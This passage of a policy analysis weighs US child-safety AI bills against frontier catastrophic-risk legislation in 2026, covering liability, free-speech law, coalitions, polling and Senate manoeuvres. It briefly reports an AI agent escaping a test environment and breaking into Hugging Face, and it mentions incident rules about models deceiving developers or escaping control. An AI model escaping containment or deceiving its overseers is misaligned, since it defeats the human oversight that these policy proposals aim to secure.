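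KOSA's list of harms does not cover the virus. After an attack, victims could try to sue under the AI LEAD Act, but the company would argue that the biologist's crime caused the deaths. The September draft has the opposite gap, since encouraging one teenager's suicide, though a terrible harm, is not the kind of catastrophe the negotiators described.

Fully repairing the safeguards would protect people from both dangers. But the company could satisfy either law with a narrower repair that leaves the other danger in place. It could comply with KOSA by limiting how long minors can chat, and with the frontier duty by blocking questions about viruses.

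The standard of reasonable care transfers easily from social media to catastrophic risk, because any court or agency can ask what a company should have foreseen and done. The negotiators seem to have recognised that enforcement is harder to transfer, because their draft let officials demand evidence before anyone was hurt.

### Why a duty enforced after injury works better for repeated harms

When a harm happens often, each case makes the next one easier to prevent and to prove. A platform may not foresee the first time a feature worsens an eating disorder, but after hundreds of complaints it can no longer claim ignorance. Researchers can compare groups of users, and courts can order the company to produce internal documents that show what it knew. The states' case against Meta followed this pattern before the August 2026 settlement.

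The first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and a good rule adopted afterwards would come too late for them. The company could also argue more plausibly that nobody could have foreseen an event that had never happened, though its own safety tests might contradict that claim.

The threat of a lawsuit can still encourage precautions, but it weakens when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a $5 billion precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But if the company could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is $1 billion, and it would skip the precaution if it considered only its own costs.

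Mandatory insurance could reduce this problem, because an insurer would inspect the company and charge it more if it were careless. But insurers set prices using past losses, and there are none for an unprecedented catastrophe.

Smaller incidents do give warning of catastrophic risks, and a law can make use of them. Lau and colleagues recount that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Officials learned that a developer's containment had failed even though no one had died.

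The FRONTIER Act would make companies report events of this kind. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical incident require no injury, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. These three cover theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around restrictions. If such incidents are common, regulators can learn from them much as the FTC learns from complaints about social media.

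Legislators can also combine duties to prevent harm with liability after it occurs. Democrats proposed both approaches on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A House member released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, while Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks. Lawsuits would still be useful for the many smaller injuries AI causes, even if officials checked the most dangerous models before release.

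### What the First Amendment allows

A duty of care can become a speech restriction if companies have to decide which lawful material is harmful. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform can be exercising its own free speech when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Court left open whether this applies to an algorithm that only gives users more of what they have watched.

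Reason says the law already protects social media platforms from a duty of care over speech that their algorithms promote, but this does not hold for every design duty. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, declined to block most of a California law on addictive feeds. The judges thought that whether a recommendation algorithm expresses a company's views depends on how it works. They blocked a rule about showing a post's like count because it singled out particular content.

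KOSA has elements of both kinds of rule. A limit on autoplay can apply equally to cooking videos and extreme dieting videos. But if the FTC sues because autoplay contributed to an eating disorder, the platform will say that the dieting videos caused the harm and that the government is punishing it for showing them. The bill's protection for viewpoints would help the FTC, though it might not satisfy a judge who thinks the duty depends on content.

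The law on age verification has become more favourable to states. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires many pornographic sites to check users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a state to satisfy than strict scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them and that checking adults' ages is a normal part of doing so.

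That reasoning does not clearly cover age checks for social media or general chatbots, where most material is lawful for teenagers. In July 2026 the court also declined to block a Texas law requiring age checks in app stores, but Lau and colleagues point out that the order was procedural and did not settle whether the law was constitutional. The constitutionality of age checks matters little for a frontier duty, because a developer can test whether its model can help make a weapon without knowing users' ages.

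Compelled risk reports matter more for frontier AI law. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 children's privacy law, required companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept that requirement blocked. It applied strict scrutiny because the state was making companies give opinions about controversial speech and pushing them to restrict it. Strict scrutiny applied even though companies would have submitted the reports to the state in confidence.

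A month later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Neither case involved AI safety plans, but AI developers could cite both against laws such as SB 53, which require them to publish their views on dangerous capabilities and acceptable precautions.

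The frontier laws have a good defence against this challenge. The Ninth Circuit objected to making companies assess the risk of children's exposure to disfavoured speech, but it suggested that reports on other risks might be acceptable. A plan to keep thieves from copying model weights, or to stop a model from escaping its developer's control, has little to do with anyone's opinions. Courts also give states more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's products.

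A weapons assessment is a harder case because the model's dangerous output consists of words. Still, a state can ask a company whether those words would help someone make a nerve agent without asking it to judge political or cultural speech. That requirement would probably be much easier to defend in court than one to report on content that might upset children.

The conclusions in a published plan may be the part most vulnerable to legal challenge, because a statement such as "the remaining risk is acceptable" is a disputed opinion, while "the model completed six of ten tests" is a fact about a product. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to publish test methods, results and incidents, and by asking for fewer broad judgments. This would also make the plans more useful to outsiders. The same approach would help the September draft, which would have required developers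 to assess and report serious risks, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026).

The power to block a release could create another First Amendment problem. If a court regarded a model as speech, an order blocking its release would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which courts rarely allow. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech. But programmers exchange ideas by reading source code, and nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a court might see the model more as a machine than as speech.

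The negotiators' plan to let companies go to federal court would help in either case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required prompt review of film censorship by a judge. A blocking order that lasted for months before a hearing would be harder to defend.

### Is "reasonable care" too vague?

Companies' second constitutional objection rests on due process, under which a law may be invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Senator Rand Paul made a version of this argument against KOSA.

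A frontier developer could make a similar complaint. Experts disagree about which tests show that a model is safe, so a company might do everything its own scientists recommend and still lose the right to release its model. Officials could also abuse an unclear standard by approving one company's model and blocking a rival's. This risk is serious when the same official would judge the precautions and seek to stop the release.

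Supporters can reply that courts have applied the standard of reasonable care to new technologies for more than a century. Doctors, carmakers and drug companies work under standards no statute spells out completely. A precise list of required precautions would also become outdated, and developers could follow it while ignoring a new danger they knew about.

That reply is more convincing when applied to compensation after an accident than to a power to block a product. A jury can look at what happened and ask which precautions were missing, while an official deciding before release has to predict both the danger and the value of the precautions, with less evidence.

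Agencies can reduce the uncertainty by writing rules. KOSA would have the FTC publish guidance with examples. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. Developers would then know more about what officials expected and could not define reasonable care for themselves.

Common practice could provide some of the content of the duty of care, such as the safety plans and risk assessments that CSIS found in every scheme it compared. A developer that had neither would struggle to show that it had been careful. But a court should not treat following common practice as sufficient, since all the leading companies might be under the same pressure to release quickly. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, a federal appeals court held that an entire industry can fall below reasonable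 care.

Even defined terms leave some room for judgment, as the dispute over acceptable risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. A more workable law might require every large developer to run specific tests and report incidents, with a general duty of care for dangers those requirements miss. A company could then know most of its obligations in advance, and officials would need strong evidence before using the general duty to stop a release.

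## Which groups, legislators and voters support both causes

A frontier AI law that combined specific tests with a general duty of care would still need votes, and its supporters would naturally seek them among people who work on child safety. Some of these people have asked Congress for binding rules on frontier models. Others have taken no position, and Ted Cruz, the Republican sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, blocked an AI safety bill in September 2026.

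### The September 2026 letter to Senate leaders

On September 16, while Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their draft, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer about what a frontier AI bill should contain, in a letter that ARI (2026) published. Most of the signatories work on AI safety, consumer protection or government reform. Three work mainly on children, young people or families: Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Design It For Us, a youth-led campaign for safer social media.

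The signatories wrote that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. Independent evaluators would have to examine models before companies used them internally and before release. They also wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter rules than Congress. The Senate draft would have removed that right for some risks.

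The letter mentions chatbot rules for children once, near the end, among "other important measures" that deserve attention. Congress could therefore have met all of the letter's minimum demands without doing anything specifically for children. The three signatures are better evidence of support for frontier rules than an endorsement of a combined bill would be, because a children's group might back such a bill only for its provisions for children.

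Several of the groups closest to bereaved parents did not sign, including Fairplay, ParentsTogether, Parents SOS and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. They may not have been invited, and small organisations have good reasons to stick to their subject, so their absence is not evidence of opposition. But Fairplay joined Common Sense Media and 75 other organisations in opposing the state-law moratorium in 2025. Defending state laws that already protected children appealed to more child-safety groups than asking for new rules on weapons and loss of control.

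Signing a letter also takes little effort. Common Sense Media's long policy paper, *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), is a better guide to its priorities. It covers age assurance, privacy, platform accountability, AI and digital literacy. The AI chapter has sections on companion chatbots and "high-risk AI applications" but none on catastrophic risk. Common Sense Media has added its name to the frontier campaign, but there is no sign that it would delay a good chatbot bill to get a frontier rule.

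### The Alliance for a Better Future

The Institute for Family Studies also belongs to a conservative coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, which began as a group chat. Littlejohn writes in *Fighting for a Better Future* that at most a few dozen conservatives were working on AI policy in mid-2025, and that many of them used the chat to organise against the moratorium. At a meeting in early September, participants produced an agenda and a slogan, "no preemption without protection". The organisers soon decided they needed a permanent organisation to pursue the agenda.

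Alliance for Better Future launched on March 23, 2026. Its chairman, Tim Estes, is an AI entrepreneur, and its chief executive, Janet Kelly, was Virginia's health secretary under a Republican governor. Littlejohn, who works at the think tank American Compass, chairs its policy council, which has members from nine organisations, including the Family Policy Alliance, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The alliance's launch release, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), also named the Heritage Foundation, but The Daily Signal later corrected its report to say that Heritage was not a member.

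The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reports that the money would pay for federal and state lobbying and for advertising featuring parents, creators and workers.

The coalition's agenda covers families, jobs and what it calls "American AI the American Way". The last of these comes closest to catastrophic risk, because it includes stopping billionaires from building AI that endangers national security. But the launch materials contain no proposal to test frontier models or report serious incidents. The launch video's script includes the question "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" An AI safety researcher might ask this about a model escaping its developer, but the script goes on to describe suicide notes and online predators. In an interview for *New AI coalition targets Washington,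 Big Tech* (Macias, 2026), Kelly also framed the choice as whether the technology would help children or harm them.

The slogan would allow a trade in which Congress overrides state laws if it passes strong enough protections for families, workers and communities. SB 53 is not an obvious part of that trade. Two of the alliance's members, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, attended the White House meetings in June about exchanging preemption for child-safety laws. The signatories of the September letter, by contrast, asked Congress to preserve strong state laws on AI generally.

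Accounts differ on which side the alliance is on. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics, calls it a "pro-AI group" and an ally of Leading the Future, the industry-funded political committee. She reports that it spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, all of whom lost. That spending does not establish the alliance's views on regulation. The label is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of the alliance's founders or with The Daily Signal's report, which presented Leading the Future's spending as the kind the alliance wanted to counter.

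### Money from AI safety donors

Humans First, a conservative campaign for AI regulation, has the best-documented connection to AI safety money. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that it grew out of a project set up by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The project's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Humans First began as an alliance of left and right, then relaunched in April 2026 under Amy Kremer, who helped organise the pro-Trump rally of January 6, 2021.

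Critics on the right called it "astroturf", a campaign that hides rich donors behind apparent grassroots support. The publisher Jordan Schachtel thought someone had repackaged a regulatory programme to sell it to conservatives. Curtis (2026) made a broader version of the charge in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, on the conservative site Townhall.

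Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not donated to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had separated from the center before she arrived, and that she had taken none of his money. Her denial could be true even if the Examiner's account is too, since she was describing the group's present funding and the Examiner its origins. She said she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves.

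In May, more than 60 Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Kremer had moved from concern about children to a demand stricter than anything in SB 53. The group's origins explain why it had that demand ready, but they do not show that she was insincere.

Much larger sums have gone to elections. Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Gage puts Anthropic's contribution at $40 million. In July the group announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

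Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises safety groups for raising money through nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. Leading the Future names all the donors to its main committee, but according to Transformer, the group's nonprofit arm almost certainly has undisclosed donors.

The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, has combined the two causes. Its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes a race to superintelligence and promises to strengthen families. Dawn reports that the institute was spending $8 million on advertisements in five states under the title "Protect What's Human".

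In each of these cases, the money went to a group that was already part of the AI safety movement or had grown out of it, not to an established children's group such as Fairplay. Donors have helped build new coalitions around both causes, which is different from buying the support of parents who were already lobbying for KOSA before ChatGPT existed.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

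Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are the clearest supporters of both causes in Congress. They introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, and a month later introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about the same threshold as California's. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers would have to take part. On request, they would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Testers would use methods at least as strong as those of real attackers to estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident:

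- loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer
- an adversary turning the system into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure such as power or water
- serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market

A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

The bill's text does not require government approval, although the magazine Reason described it that way. A developer complies by joining the programme and supplying what the department requests. If testers found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, they would give the company a report and recommend precautions, but the bill would still allow the company to release the model.

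Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, covering licensing and other subjects. It would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, lists national security, civil liberties and jobs as the concerns behind the bill, which does not mention children. Hawley and Blumenthal kept the testing programme and the ban on AI companions in separate bills, although they could have combined them.

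The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0. The evaluation bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action there by June 2026. The choice of committee may explain this difference as much as the bills' subjects do, because Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on Judiciary, but Hawley does not sit on Commerce.

Committee membership does less to explain the number of supporters. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists two co-sponsors, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who joined in March. KOSA had 76 co-sponsors by that summer. Most of them had therefore not co-sponsored the bill to require testing of frontier models, although a senator can support a bill without co-sponsoring it.

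The agent incidents of summer 2026 gave the sponsors a new argument. In September, they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, saying that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Which child-safety sponsors support frontier rules

The table compares seven prominent supporters of child-safety bills.

| Legislator | Child-safety work | Record on frontier AI |
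|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) | GUARD Act | Wrote the evaluation bill |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | KOSA, GUARD Act | Co-wrote the evaluation bill |
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | KOSA | Co-sponsors the evaluation bill, but later negotiated a trade with no reported frontier rules |
| Amy Klobuchar (D) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Negotiated the September draft |
| Andy Kim (D) | CHAT Act 2.0 | Says voluntary commitments are not enough |
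| Ted Cruz (R) | TAKE IT DOWN Act, CHATBOT Act | Negotiated the September draft, but blocked another safety bill |
| Mike Johnson (R) | Let the KIDS Act reach a vote | Opposed acting on AI before the election |

Senator Blackburn added her name to the evaluation bill, and she seems to have included both Hawley–Blumenthal proposals, that bill and the GUARD Act, in the same March draft as KOSA. The draft's contents page, published by her office, has one title for the GUARD Act and another whose main headings match those of the evaluation bill.

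Cruz has the most mixed record. On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz had spent that month negotiating his own frontier bill, so he did not oppose every binding rule.

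Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Johnson joined AI executives at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he offered "steady hands" but no legislation. The executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and had his staff negotiate over KOSA, but he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

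The Republican split was visible again the next day, when Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that break into computer systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes him as at odds with much of his party. He argued that an AI agent is a product, so a company that makes one recklessly should pay if the agent shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. He and Blumenthal had made the same argument about chatbots and children.

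Two other Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, put more weight on competition with China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, raised harm to children and asked the witnesses about incident reporting. She did not endorse a bill, but her questions are a small sign that a senator worried about children may be interested in the methods of frontier AI law. The Democrats wanted mandatory standards.

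Thune also disagreed with Trump about Congress's role in AI. In Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, he said of frontier models that "Guardrails there make sense to me". He was not known for work on child safety, so Republicans can come to support AI guardrails without first championing that cause.

In the House, the frontier bills have sponsors from both parties. Besides the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, Solender describes a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person can operate. But far fewer Republicans have sponsored frontier rules than child safety rules. In the table, all three Democrats favour binding rules, while the Republicans disagree with one another.

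### What voters support

Polls show large majorities for both causes, but few questions isolate catastrophic risk. Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a repost of a *National Review* article, gives results from Gallup, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, an article promoting HB 286, cites a survey of Utah voters without saying who sponsored it. The Alliance for a Better Future hired the polling firm OnMessage for its March launch.

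| Sponsor | Who answered | What the question concerned | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, 2025 | Americans | Barring chatbots from sexual conversations with minors | 91% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Americans | Putting AI safety first, even if it slows innovation | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Republicans | Limits on what AI is allowed to do | 82% |
| Not named, 2026 | Utah voters | Protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children" | 90% |
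| Alliance for a Better Future, 2026 | Likely voters | Safeguards for consumers and children, or no restrictions | 81% |

Every named sponsor in the table except Gallup campaigns for AI safeguards. These sponsors chose the questions, though that does not make their results false. The alliance offered voters a choice between safeguards and companies operating "without restrictions", which few politicians defend. It also asked them to choose between a candidate who wants to protect the public, "especially minors", and one who says restrictions would let China get ahead. Voters preferred the first by 77% to 13%. The Daily Signal summarised this as a preference for a candidate who "protects minors", although the question also covered protecting adults from misinformation.

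Like a combined bill, the Utah question could win a yes from a voter who cared only about children and from one who cared only about biological weapons, so the 90% figure does not show how many wanted the frontier half. HB 286 failed despite that level of support.

There is little evidence by party. Gallup's survey of more than 3,000 adults found that majorities in both parties favored keeping rules on "AI safety and data security", but respondents could have agreed because they were worried about stolen bank details. The Future of Life Institute polled only Republicans. It found that 70% thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, and 71% expected AI to make it harder for children to think for themselves. The alliance's release singled out Republican primary voters as strong supporters but gave no separate figure for them.

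Support also tends to fall when a question mentions a specific burden. In Common Sense Media's own polling, 95% of adults agreed that children need protection from certain online material and features, but only a little over 60% supported age verification for social media and games, and just over half supported it for AI. Support for a rule on frontier AI might fall similarly if pollsters mentioned slower releases or higher costs, though such a rule wouldn't require most people to show identification.

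People can support a policy in a poll without basing their vote on it. In Utah, 76% "strongly" supported the safety protocols, which shows how firmly they agreed but not how much the issue mattered to them compared with taxes or housing. The best evidence on priorities comes from the November 2026 election, when 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question also combined two subjects, and in the same election voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Some of the strongest feeling about AI may therefore concern land, water and electricity bills.

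Republicans who had worked on either cause also gained little from the results. Jon Husted, who co-wrote the CHAT Act 2.0 to protect minors from chatbots, lost his Ohio Senate seat after two political committees that favour AI regulation campaigned against him. Most of the Republicans whom Public First's network supported also lost, though Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so these defeats had more to do with party than with AI. But they gave other Republicans no evidence that supporting AI safeguards would help them keep their seats.

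### Why some supporters move from one cause to the other

The campaigners and legislators who support both causes usually distrust technology companies. Hawley, Blumenthal and Kremer see a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide as evidence that companies release products without making them safe. If that is true, there is little reason to trust the same companies with a model that could break into a hospital's computers.

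Other politicians generally prefer light regulation but make an exception for children. They can support parental controls and leave frontier models to voluntary commitments without contradicting themselves. Trump's executive order took the same approach, making an exception for child-safety laws but not for laws on frontier models.

The AI industry has found this second position useful. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, published by Semafor, reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm ran advertisements urging lawmakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property through standards that would let American companies win. CNBC found that Leading the Future and its main rival both wanted to protect children online, but differed most over whether federal law should override state AI laws. A legislator's view on that question, or on whether companies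 should evaluate their own models, is therefore a better guide to their vote on frontier AI bills than their record of supporting child safety.

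## Whether child safety helps or displaces catastrophic-risk legislation

A legislator can support child safety without supporting rules for frontier AI, but child-safety campaigns could still affect frontier bills. They could help by convincing Congress that AI companies need rules, or hurt by using up the time and public anger that a frontier bill would need. Writers on AI policy were making both arguments by late 2025, and the events of 2026 offer some evidence on each.

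### The case that child safety helps

Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, said that concern about children had made safety a subject in AI politics. Before that, he thought, the main question had been "how do we win the race against China". Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reported his comments shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064.

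Weiss's argument holds only if legislators who accept that chatbots can harm a teenager will also listen to other warnings about AI. That is plausible for Congress, where the parents' testimony of September 2025 led to several bills. It fits California less well, because the legislature there passed SB 1047, its first frontier AI bill, in August 2024, two months before Megan Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot and a child's death.

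Weiss also argued that AI products for children should have to pass a test before they are sold, as car seats must pass a crash test. He preferred the original version of AB 1064, which would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. He expected a general search for harmful behaviour to benefit other people too, not only children. Transformer suggested that such testing, applied broadly, could also help with models that assist weapons development or escape human control.

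The car seat comparison is weakest for those last dangers. Engineers know what a crash looks like, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model would evade its developer. Tests of a finished chatbot, like the SAFE KIDS Act's audits, would also reveal little about the underlying model. The principle of independent testing before release still applies, but legislators would have to design the tests for frontier models separately.

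Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that she would rather regulate how companies design products than wait for particular harms. Design rules can cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. She added that adults are as vulnerable as children to flattery and persuasion, so they would benefit from such rules too. Her argument is a good reason to extend chatbot protections to everyone. But a rule against manipulative chatbots would not make a company test an unreleased model for its ability to design a virus.

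### Why narrow fixes could waste the opportunity

Anton Leicht wrote *AI & Child Safety* after the Raine family sued OpenAI. He agreed that children's deaths had created an unusual chance to regulate AI, but feared that legislators would use it for age checks and special modes for minors. The public would then think the problem had been dealt with, he feared, and pressure for broader rules would fade.

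Leicht also expected narrow measures to fail to protect children. Children lie about their age, borrow accounts or move to services with fewer safeguards. After Britain's Online Safety Act introduced age checks, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply. Companies could then blame the child or the parents for getting around the protection. He thought this was a major reason AI companies would support such laws.

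His claim that age limits "really work nowhere" is too strong. A rise in VPN downloads shows that many people avoided the checks, but it doesn't show how many children the checks stopped. A system that keeps out some 12-year-olds may be worth having, even if determined 16-year-olds get past it.

The point about blame has better support, because OpenAI argued in the Raine case that Adam had broken its terms of use. But OpenAI could make that argument without any child-safety law, and legislators can write a law that weakens it. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, for example, compliance would not be a defence against other lawsuits.

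Leicht predicted that a narrow law would end the pressure to legislate. This is still untested in Congress, which has not passed a chatbot law for children. California passed one, SB 243, and the pressure there did not fade, so Leicht was probably wrong on this point. But the law that followed, SB 1119, also concerned companion chatbots, not frontier models, which supports Leicht's view that the pressure could go on producing narrow laws.

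The larger weakness in his case is that, as he admitted, he had no settled policy to propose instead. He warned against rules that assume today's chatbots will remain the standard product and against tests that companies can easily game. He leaned towards having government-licensed private organisations check AI companies, mainly for near-term harms. A senator who wanted to act quickly could already find bills on parental controls, but none on how persuasive AI should treat everyone.

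California has since advanced something close to his preferred method. According to Lau and colleagues, Newsom signed two bills in early September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These bills were separate from the 13 child-safety bills he signed the next day.

### One general law or several separate ones

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, was glad that legislators were taking child safety seriously, but he told Transformer that he worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Ideally, he would like federal rules on transparency and audits for frontier companies' safety practices to cover risks to children among other risks.

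His argument depends on the same company, and often the same model, creating both kinds of risk. A general law would make the company review its safety practices as a whole instead of making a narrow fix to satisfy each law.

Brundage compares existing laws with an ideal one that Congress has never been close to passing. If legislators wait for that law, teenagers and everyone else go without protection in the meantime. Utah's HB 286, which was fairly close to his design, failed.

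The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) reached the opposite conclusion in *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*, which criticises Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft national AI law for including KOSA, an online-safety bill. ITIF liked KOSA's parental controls and transparency rules but wanted Congress to consider them separately, arguing that packaging them with unrelated proposals makes serious debate harder.

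Legislating on child safety and AI separately makes sense for some subjects. For example, Congress can regulate autoplay on a video app without deciding how to test frontier models. Separation makes less sense for a general assistant that talks to a suicidal 15-year-old, because that is both a child-safety problem and an AI problem.

Besides giving procedural advice, ITIF opposed the draft's duties of care, its ban on AI companions for minors and its repeal of Section 230, the law that limits platforms' liability for what users post. It would presumably oppose these provisions in separate bills too. The article also proposes no rules on catastrophic risk that Congress could pass separately.

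The states' record supports ITIF on tactics, since only separate frontier bills became law. But separation helps frontier legislation only where it can win enough votes on its own, and no frontier bill had done so in Congress by December 2026.

### The AI markup that Cruz cancelled

The most direct evidence that child safety displaced other AI legislation is one decision by Ted Cruz. Stan reports that Cruz had scheduled an AI markup in the Senate Commerce Committee before the August recess, then cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. On August 5 the committee unanimously approved its four child-safety bills. Birnbaum (2026) called this the panel's most serious effort of the year to regulate social media in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*.

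If Cruz's explanation is accurate, child safety took up the committee's time. That did not necessarily set back catastrophic-risk rules, because it is unclear which AI bills the committee would otherwise have considered. Cruz has long wanted to override state AI laws. In October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that he still wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". A July markup could therefore have advanced a bill that weakened frontier regulation.

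Cruz also may not have had a bill ready. His talks with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had not produced an agreement by late September, and Everett and Gold quote him as "frustrated" by that. A chair who lacks the votes for one bill has good reason to take up another, and child safety is an easy explanation to give in public. There is no evidence that Cruz was hiding his motive, but the cancellation itself does little to show whether he was.

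The Senate Commerce Committee also had a chance to consider frontier-model legislation after the child-safety bills had left the committee and were no longer taking up its time. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) describes a markup on September 16, six weeks after the child-safety votes, where the committee approved a bill by Cruz on government pressure over speech, a subject unrelated to children or frontier models.

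House leaders had unused days in September and chose not to use them for AI legislation, so lack of time was not the main constraint. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until members had passed AI safeguards. On September 18, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the election. The House had passed the KIDS Act in June.

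### The frontier proposals of September and October

Because time was short, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on September 16 to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch". The company, not the government, would have decided when to use it.

Rand Paul objected to the AI "kill switch" bill. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

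Paul had also voted against KOSA, so adding child protections to Kennedy's bill would probably not have won his support. The Senate never voted on the kill switch, so his objection is little evidence of how many senators supported it. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session.

Mark Warner's bill to give the government early access to AI models failed in the same way when Cruz objected on September 29. Belmore reports that two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. So senators could still move legislation quickly when nobody objected.

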